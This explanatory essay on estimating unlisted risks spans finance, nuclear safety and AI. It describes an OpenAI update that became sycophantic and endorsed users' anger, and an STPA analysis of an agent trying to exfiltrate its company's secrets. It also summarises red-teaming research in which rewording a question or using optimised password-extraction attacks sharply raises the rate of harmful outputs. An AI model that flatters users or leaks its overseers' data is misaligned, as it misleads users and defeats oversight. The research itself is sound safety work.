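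### A bound for decisions chosen from the sample

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody used the trials to design the system. An optimiser breaks this assumption because it picks the decision that looks best on the same scenarios. Marco Campi, Simone Garatti and others have developed a bound that allows for this.

Suppose an optimiser chooses a decision using N scenarios, each of which imposes a requirement, such as a limit on losses. The risk is the probability that a new scenario would violate its requirement. The complexity, k, is the smallest number of scenarios that would have been enough to produce the same decision, and it must include every listed scenario that the decision already violates. The user picks a small number β, the chance of the bound being wrong, and solves this equation for t between 0 and 1:

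(β/N) × [C(k, k) + C(k+1, k)t + … + C(N−1, k)t^(N−1−k)] = C(N, k) × t^(N−k)

As before, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With probability at least 1 − β, the risk is at most 1 − t. Intuitively, if three scenarios out of 1,000 were enough to determine the decision, the other 997 served roughly as an independent test, which the decision passed. The bound holds for any distribution, as long as the scenarios are independent draws from it.

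Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, published software that does the calculation. In one of their examples, a pension fund divides its money among eight funds to minimise 95% CVaR, using 1,255 trading days. With β set at one in a million, they report a complexity of 3 and an upper bound of 2.03% on the risk. If the pension fund had chosen its portfolio without looking at these days, and none of them had violated the requirement, the ordinary bound at the same confidence would have been 1.1%. The reported bound is higher because the same data are used both to choose the portfolio and to bound its risk.

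However, the reported complexity looks too low. In a 95% CVaR calculation, about 63 of the 1,255 days should have losses beyond the VaR threshold, and all of them count toward the complexity as defined. A complexity of 63 would raise the bound to about 9%, which is also more plausible because about 5% of days exceed the threshold by construction. The 2% may apply to a slightly different problem from the one described, though this does not cast doubt on the theorem.

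Like VaR, even a correct bound does not measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold. The days are also not independent, because turbulent days tend to cluster.

### Extrapolating from bad cases to worse ones

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves, whatever distribution the data come from. An analyst can fit the right curve to the worst cases seen so far and extend it to worse ones.

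In finance, Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, use the fact that many distributions of large losses look similar at different scales. If β₀ is a share of worst cases with plenty of data and β is a smaller one, then approximately

CVaR for the worst β = (β₀/β)^ξ × CVaR for the worst β₀

where ξ measures how heavy the tail is. For a CVaR of 100 in the worst 5% and ξ = 0.3, the CVaR in the worst 0.5% is about 200. Small errors in ξ matter more the further the analyst extrapolates. For the worst 0.01%, the answer is about 350 if ξ is 0.2 and 1,200 if it is 0.4.

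The method assumes that a catastrophe is a larger version of an ordinary bad day, which may be true of a market crash but is not true of a cyberattack that stops all payments.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer might test a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and then receive millions from the public. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict the worst of the later prompts from the earlier ones. A test in which every answer is harmless still contains information, because the model may have been closer to a harmful answer on some prompts than on others. They therefore measured p, the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and turned it into a score:

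score = −ln(−ln p)

Let S be the share of prompts that score above some level. Among the highest scores, ln S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so ln S = a × score + b. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score expected among n prompts is then −(ln n + b)/a.

Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

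| Prompts this risky or worse | Score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 7% |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful answer, but according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts will often produce one.

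Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings, including much smaller tests. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

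In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

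They also found that a question's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one rewording raised this to 19%. A list can therefore include a question but omit a wording that makes a harmful answer much more likely.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can handle new wordings, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of request.

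The forecasts have failed on new kinds of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum show how this can happen with a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its results describes only ordinary attacks. They conclude that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones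 can work.

Their solution is to train the model until its worst cases do lie on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so somebody has to know about those prompts first.

Checking an extrapolation's accuracy is also hard. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, calls this "extremely difficult in practice", since the events needed for the check are missing from the data. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only because they generated the larger set of prompts themselves.

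### Where the assumptions break

None of these formulas applies directly to a list that people wrote. If twelve experts name forty threats, the number of threats that only one expert named resembles f₁, but the experts took their threats from their reading and from conversations with one another rather than from a random sample of future events.

The nearest substitute is to have two teams write lists separately. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 30 in total, and since the teams found 25 between them, five are missing. This method works for estimating the number of animals in a population, which ecologists do by catching, marking and releasing them. Two teams of experts with the same training will tend to find the same hazards and overlook the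 same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method also estimates only the number of missing hazards, not their probability, and five missing hazards could be trivial or account for most of the risk.

With a true random sample, the future may still differ from the past. Let d be the total variation distance between the two, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Then for any event,

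future probability ≤ past probability + d

After n clean trials, the bound on future failures is therefore 3/n + d. More data reduces 3/n but not d. Three million clean trials support a claim of about one in a million only if d is much smaller than one in a million, and nobody can know this about a financial market or the users of a new AI model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result for extrapolation. Two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough.

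An adversary increases the risk by deliberately looking for the unlisted case. In the fuzzing example, a random input had a 7 in a million chance of taking an unexplored path after 12 hours. Someone who tried a million such inputs would almost certainly find one, and someone who read the code could look for one directly. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its Good–Turing estimate of risk to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient, which excludes a government's hackers.

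Finally, a bound on probability limits only one factor in u × m. Suppose a bank shows that unlisted events have a probability below 0.3% a month. If the worst of them would cost £10 million, the expected loss is at most £30,000 a month, but if one could cost £10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as £30 million a month. Statistics can help with m only when the unlisted losses resemble the listed ones. Otherwise the bank needs some physical or contractual limit on what it can lose.

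### Nuclear accidents, predicted and observed

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare small predicted probabilities with experience. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, based on two American plants, estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). When the tsunami reached Fukushima in March 2011, the world's commercial power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. By the end of that month, cores had melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima.

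That makes five melted cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives three accidents, or one per 4,800 reactor-years. The table shows how surprising these totals would be if melts were independent and each rate were correct for every reactor.

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected by 2011 | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.7 | 4% | 0.1% |
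| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's goal for US plants) | 1.5 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 4.8 | 86% | 53% |

Defenders of the assessments object that the study did not cover all of the world's reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with dangerous features that the American plants lacked. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one accident leaves two accidents, and the study's rate would produce at least two about 16% of the time. The study also deserves credit for concluding, four years before Three Mile Island, that small leaks and human error mattered more than large pipe breaks.

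Critics reply that it is easy to find a reason to exclude an accident after it has happened, and that the next one will have special features too. Some would add partial melts at early plants to the count, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Critics also have a good argument against counting Fukushima as one accident. Three reactors melted because one wave disabled them all, and an analysis that treats each reactor separately leaves that scenario out. Counting the accident once ignores this omission and so makes the prediction look better.

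The critics have the stronger argument about the worldwide record up to 2011, which fits an estimate of one in 20,000 poorly. But the record does not rule out one in 10,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident.

Reactors have since run for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate is below about one in 2,000 per reactor-year. A run this long without a melt would have a 74% chance at a rate of one in 20,000 and a 14% chance at one in 3,000, so it favours the lower rate by about five to one. A lower rate would mean either that the assessments were closer to the truth than the earlier record suggested or that the backup pumps and generators owners installed after Fukushima have made their plants safer.

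For some newer designs, manufacturers estimate less than one core melt per million reactor-years. Testing that estimate with the 3/n rule would take three million reactor-years without a core melt, which the world's 440 or so reactors would need almost 7,000 years to accumulate. Until then, the estimate depends on the engineers' argument, and the chance that the argument is unsound probably contributes more to the risk of a melt than the estimated rate does.

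## Widening the list, and safeguards that do not depend on one

People can reduce the unlisted part of a risk even when nobody can estimate it. In the expression u × m, finding a missing scenario lowers u, because the scenario's probability moves to its own row in the list, and people can then plan for that scenario. A safeguard that limits the damage from any cause lowers m, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

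### Starting from failure

In 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, complained that banks were still testing themselves against mild scenarios. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, the FSA thought firms assumed short shocks and took little account of long disruptions like the one then under way. It recommended reverse stress tests, which start from failure and work backwards to what could cause it.

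The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over bank supervision in 2013, kept the idea. The *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) chapter of its rulebook requires a bank to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure exceeds the bank's own risk appetite, the bank must address it. The PRA's accompanying guidance, *Reverse stress testing* (2015), describes the exercise as a way to make firms more aware of weaknesses in their business models. The PRA updated the statement containing this guidance with effect from 1 July 2026, according to Prentice's *The UK's Banking Regulator Sets Out Its Supervisory Expectations*.

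A business plan can become unviable while a bank still has plenty of capital. If Dexia's managers had been asked what would make the bank fail, they would almost certainly have named lenders refusing to renew their loans, which the 2011 European stress test did not cover. Reverse testing also helps with the problem Haldane described, that staff had no reason to show management a severe scenario, because it fixes the severity in advance. But staff can still dismiss the scenario they find as too unlikely to matter. A reverse test at Fukushima would have led quickly to a wave higher than ten metres, but TEPCO's managers already had a scenario with such a wave in their files.

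*Reverse sensitivity testing* turns the idea into a calculation. The analyst chooses an increase in a risk measure such as CVaR, then finds the smallest change in the scenarios' probabilities, measured by relative entropy, that would produce it. The inputs whose distributions shift most are the most worrying. If a 20% rise in CVaR requires a large shift in interest rates and almost none in house prices, the bank should look at its bonds. The method would give no answer for the invented bank with ten outcomes that lose £100 million if the target were a 99% CVaR of £1,090 million, because no reweighting of the bank's list can produce that figure.

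### Searching for the worst plausible case

Instead of fixing the loss, an analyst can fix how far-fetched a scenario may be and look for the largest loss within that limit. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance:

Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r lists the values of the risk factors in a scenario, μ lists their expected values, and Cov is the matrix of their variances and covariances. The distance is roughly the number of standard deviations from the expected outcome, allowing for correlations. If shares and house prices usually fall together, a scenario in which both fall is closer to the expected outcome than one in which they move in opposite directions. The search minimises expected profit over all scenarios with Maha(r) ≤ k.

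Suppose a bank loses £3 million for each standard deviation that house prices fall and £1 million for each standard deviation that interest rates rise, and the two are uncorrelated. With k = √10, or about 3.2, the worst scenario is a fall of three standard deviations in house prices and a rise of one in interest rates, which costs the bank £10 million. Putting the whole distance into interest rates would give a loss of only £3.2 million. A reverse stress test, which would start from the £10 million loss and identify the most plausible way to incur it, would give the same worst scenario.

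Breuer and colleagues tried this on model portfolios of one-year loans worth €1 million, some in euros and some in Swiss francs. They compared a hand-picked recession, in which the economy shrank by 3%, with the worst scenario at the same distance, 5.42.

| Loans | Expected profit | Profit in the hand-picked recession | Profit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
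| Francs, stronger borrowers | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

The recession was a reasonable test for the euro loans but almost harmless for the franc loans, while an equally plausible rise in the franc cost more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators would have required. Borrowers who earned euros would have owed more in euro terms, and many would have defaulted. The franc did rise sharply after the paper appeared. A euro bought about 1.5 francs in September 2009, when it was published, and briefly bought little more than one in August 2011.

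The result depends heavily on the analyst's choice of k. For the stronger borrowers in francs, the worst scenario within four standard deviations is a fall in the franc, which slightly reduces the value of the bank's interest margin and leaves a profit of €13,859. Within six, the worst scenario is a large rise in the franc, with a loss of €135,203. A bank that stopped at four would have protected itself against a fall in the franc instead of a rise.

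The distance also depends on past data. Under a bell curve, a year 5.42 standard deviations below expectations should occur about once in 30 million years. The euro area's economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009. Breuer and colleagues write that their approach "ensures that no harmful scenarios are missed", but this holds only within the chosen distance and only for scenarios made up of their four variables (economic output, two interest rates and the exchange rate).

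A later version searches over probability distributions instead of single scenarios. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, look for the worst distribution within a given relative entropy of the bank's own. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013) they show that, in ordinary cases, the answer multiplies each scenario's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss:

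qᵢ = pᵢ e^(θLᵢ) / (p₁e^(θL₁) + … + p_N e^(θL_N))

A larger permitted distance gives a larger θ, which puts more weight on the worst losses. For the invented bank, a distance of 0.14 is enough to raise the combined probability of the ten bad outcomes from 1% to 10%, which raises the expected loss from £1 million to £10 million.

Relative entropy gives no weight to events that the original model rules out. Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge this objection but don't consider it a serious obstacle in practice, since an analyst can add distributions that are very close to those already in the set. That addresses the technical problem of approximating one distribution by another, but the method would still miss a cyberattack if the model covers only share prices. They also prove that if very large losses are common enough in the original model, the worst case is infinite for every distance above zero,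 so the method gives no usable figure.

Researchers are still working on what should count as a plausible scenario. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) derives plausible scenarios from a bank's model of extreme losses, so nobody has to pick a set of shocks by hand. At the European Central Bank, Vallotto (2025) developed indicators for judging the EU's official scenarios, some of which compare a scenario with past patterns. Both approaches make the choice of scenarios easier to defend, but neither adds hazards that are missing from the model or the historical record.

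### Unsafe instructions instead of broken parts

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed with colleagues. It can find accidents in which every part works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
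2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe instruction might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

Step three uses four standard questions. The next table applies them to the lift from the section on safety cases. In the table, "the instruction" means the command that tells the motor to move the lift.

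| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The lift stays on a burning floor with people inside |
| Giving it causes harm | The lift travels to a burning floor |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The lift moves before the doors have closed |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The motor keeps running after the lift reaches the top |

In step four, an engineer asks why the lift would travel to a burning floor. One reason is that its controller treats any signal from a call button as a passenger's request, even if the fire has damaged the button. The hazard log in the earlier example omitted this accident.

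Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to send the company's secrets outside. Mylius found human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. For instance, staff might notice an attempt but delay shutting the agent down because a project is urgent, or a command to erase the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking.

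These are sensible findings, but they are weak evidence that STPA beats other methods. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not compare STPA with an equally long brainstorming session. There is some evidence from practice at Google, where two engineers working part-time on a five-month pilot found defects and judged that an earlier analysis could have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot took little effort for a company of Google's size, but such judgements are easier to make in hindsight.

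STPA is well suited to hazards that are on the list but wrongly described. For Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, the relevant instruction is "screen this exchange", and an analyst would first ask what happens if nobody gives it. Asking next for the feedback showing that screening had taken place might have uncovered the 133 million unscreened exchanges. But somebody has to supply the losses and hazards in step one. Mylius started with a threat model that already contained 18 hazards and examined one of them in detail.

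### Red teams without a target, and scenarios from AI models

In open-ended red teaming, testers with no particular harm in mind record whatever goes wrong. Analysts then group the failures by type, and new types can be added to the list. AI developers have mostly not promised to do this, as SaferAI's scores showed. In a study published in 2022, Anthropic let about 300 crowdworkers choose how to try to get a chatbot to say something harmful, and collected almost 39,000 attempts. About 50 people made roughly four fifths of the attempts, so even a large collection can depend on what a few people think to try.

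This method can find failures that no one at the company had thought of if they show up in a conversation or a short task, but it cannot show what a million copies of a system would do to an economy. Testers also cannot safely let a catastrophe happen, so they must recognise its early signs.

AI models could do more of this work. Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it breaks the analysis into small, documented tasks that people can check. Models have become much more capable since Mylius wrote, but a model that learned from the same reports as the experts may well repeat their omissions. Developers could test this by asking a model to list hazards and comparing its list with incidents that happened after its training ended.

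The four methods repair different omissions, and each needs somebody to define something first.

| Method | Omissions it can repair | What people must define first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse stress test | Scenarios that staff dismissed or preferred not to raise | What counts as failure |
| Worst-case search | Wrong sizes and overlooked combinations of known shocks | The variables, the loss model and the distance |
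| STPA | Safeguards that don't work as described, harmful interactions between working parts | The losses and the control structure |
| Open-ended red teaming | Some failures that nobody had imagined | The system under test and what testers may do |

### Capital that ignores risk weights

Under the main Basel rules, a bank holds capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, and regulators can give government bonds a weight of zero. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, whatever their weights, and must be at least 3%. Suppose a bank has £500 million in government bonds weighted at zero and £500 million in mortgages weighted at 35%. It needs £14 million of capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, but £30 million under the leverage ratio. If the bonds fell 3% in value, the bank would lose £15 million, which is more than the first requirement and half of the second.

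In 2012 Haldane compared about 100 large banks using their accounts from before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also supports using a simple ratio, since the flat minimum required far more capital than the stress test did. But a ratio may predict failures less well once it becomes a binding rule, because banks then have a reason to manage it.

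In 2008, Lehman Brothers lowered its reported leverage with a transaction called Repo 105. It sold assets shortly before the end of a quarter and bought them back soon afterwards, which removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet on the reporting date. Its reported net leverage for the second quarter was 12.1 when it should have been 13.9. Regulators can make this harder by using daily averages instead of quarter-end figures.

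Banks can also respond by buying riskier assets, because the leverage ratio requires the same capital for a safe bond as for a speculative loan, which is a good reason to keep the risk-weighted rule as well. Neither ratio would have identified the danger at SVB, because accounting rules let the bank ignore losses on the bonds that brought it down. Its leverage ratio was about 8% at the end of 2022.

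### Charging for missing data

The Basel market-risk rules also make some allowance for ignorance. Unusually, they require a bank to hold more capital when it knows less about a risk. A bank may include a risk factor in its expected shortfall model only if it has enough real prices, for example 100 in the past year. For every other factor, it must calculate a separate loss under stress and hold capital against that loss. If the supervisor doesn't accept the bank's stress scenario, the bank must use the largest possible loss.

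A different adjustment deals with factors that have current prices but no long history. As Wang and Ziegel explain, the bank calculates expected shortfall in the worst twelve months using only the factors with data back to 2007, then scales up the result:

adjusted figure = stressed figure × (current figure with all factors ÷ current figure with the long-history factors)

If the two current figures are 80 and 64, the ratio is 1.25, and a stressed figure of 120 becomes 150. The rules set a floor of one for the ratio and require it to stay under 4/3, so the factors with long histories must account for most of the risk. The calculation assumes that the newer factors would add the same proportion in a crisis as they add now, which is least likely for a product that has never been through a crisis.

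Counting prices has a similar weakness. A security that traded every day of a calm year passes easily, though none of its prices show what happens in a crash. Banks can also pool their data to get more factors past the threshold. This improves their knowledge of ordinary prices, but it removes the extra charge even if they learn nothing about extreme ones.

### Engineering margins

Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the largest load that engineers expect in service. The extra strength protects against an unusual gust, a weak batch of metal or an error in the calculations, and the engineers need not know which of these will occur. That strength works for any cause that acts through the load on the structure, but it would not help if faulty software flew the aircraft into the ground.

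The Onagawa nuclear plant shows how much a safety margin can matter and how easily it can be used up. The 2011 earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, to just under 14 metres, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, so the plant escaped the main wave by less than a metre.

People can also mistake damage for a margin of safety. On a flight before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas burned about a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had not expected any burning. Despite the calculated safety factor, the damage was evidence that the engineers didn't understand the seal.

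### Staged deployment

A developer who releases a product to a few users first can find a fault before it harms many people. Suppose a fault harms one user in a thousand. A release to ten million people at once harms 10,000 of them, but if the developer starts with 1% of those users and notices the fault before going further, it harms 100.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not this smaller kind of update, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already crashed. The company then began releasing such updates in stages. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the safeguard did not cover one type of traffic.

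A trial release also reveals only what the developer measures. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The model turned out to be so eager to please that it endorsed people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

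Staging is least useful against rare catastrophes. If one person in ten million would use a model to build a weapon, a trial with 100,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Staging also has to begin before public release. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

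### Reports of near misses

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous in other conditions. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning, and they made the same mistake eighteen months later.

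Aviation has a system for passing on such warnings. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. If managers instead judged crews by the number of reports, the easiest way for crews to improve their ratings would be to stop reporting.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but many public databases still rely on volunteers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these databases overrepresent events that attract public attention, which may not be the most likely or the most harmful. Reports also help only if someone acts on them, and there will be no early reports of a catastrophe that has no smaller predecessors.

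### The ability to stop

On 1 August 2012 a software fault made Knight Capital, an American trading firm, send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its staff didn't know what was wrong, and their first attempt at a repair made the problem worse. A switch that cut off all trading would have limited the loss even if nobody had identified the fault.

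Stopping does not always make a system safe. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. Expecting a stop can also change how people behave. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading closed, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

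An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model also requires someone with the authority to act. In Mylius's analysis, a shutdown is delayed because a commercial deadline outweighs a security warning, and a working off switch would not prevent that delay. Developers can prepare for this by giving a named person the power to stop a system without asking permission, and by practising shutdowns.

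### How large a safeguard should be

These safeguards cost money even in years when nothing happens. Capital may make loans dearer, strong wings are heavy, and a staged release delays the benefits of a good product. In principle, a safeguard is worth having if its yearly cost is less than

u × the amount by which it reduces m

In the warehouse example, the probability of an unlisted catastrophe was 0.1% a year and the average unlisted loss was £2 billion. A safeguard that halved the loss would be worth up to £1 million a year. If the probability were 0.01%, it would be worth up to £100,000. The owner doesn't know the probability to within a factor of ten, so any choice of how large to make the safeguard is partly arbitrary. The 3% leverage ratio and the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft are also partly arbitrary, though engineers have had decades of flights to find out whether 1.5 is enough.

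AI developers have the additional problem that nobody knows what to measure, whereas engineers can measure a beam's load in tonnes or a sea wall's height in metres. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe landing must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which do not directly measure the likelihood or severity of harm. If a score of 80% on some test is considered dangerous and a model scores 60%, closing the gap could take years of progress or only a better prompt.

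The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless requires a safety margin, which should allow for improvements after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get round. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave such margins out. They also warn against measuring a model's risk only against models already on the market. If each of five successive models is 20% riskier than the one before, each increase may look acceptable, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as risky as the original.

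Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to find events with no precedent, how to add up harms as different as deaths and discrimination, and when a safety case is the right way to justify a release. Without answers to these questions, a developer can still test a model with better tools and more attempts than users are likely to have, and set the model's limits based on the results. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data, because knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to extract than knowledge that a filter blocks. Ziosi and colleagues report that removal appears to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. It also requires the developer to decide which knowledge is dangerous.
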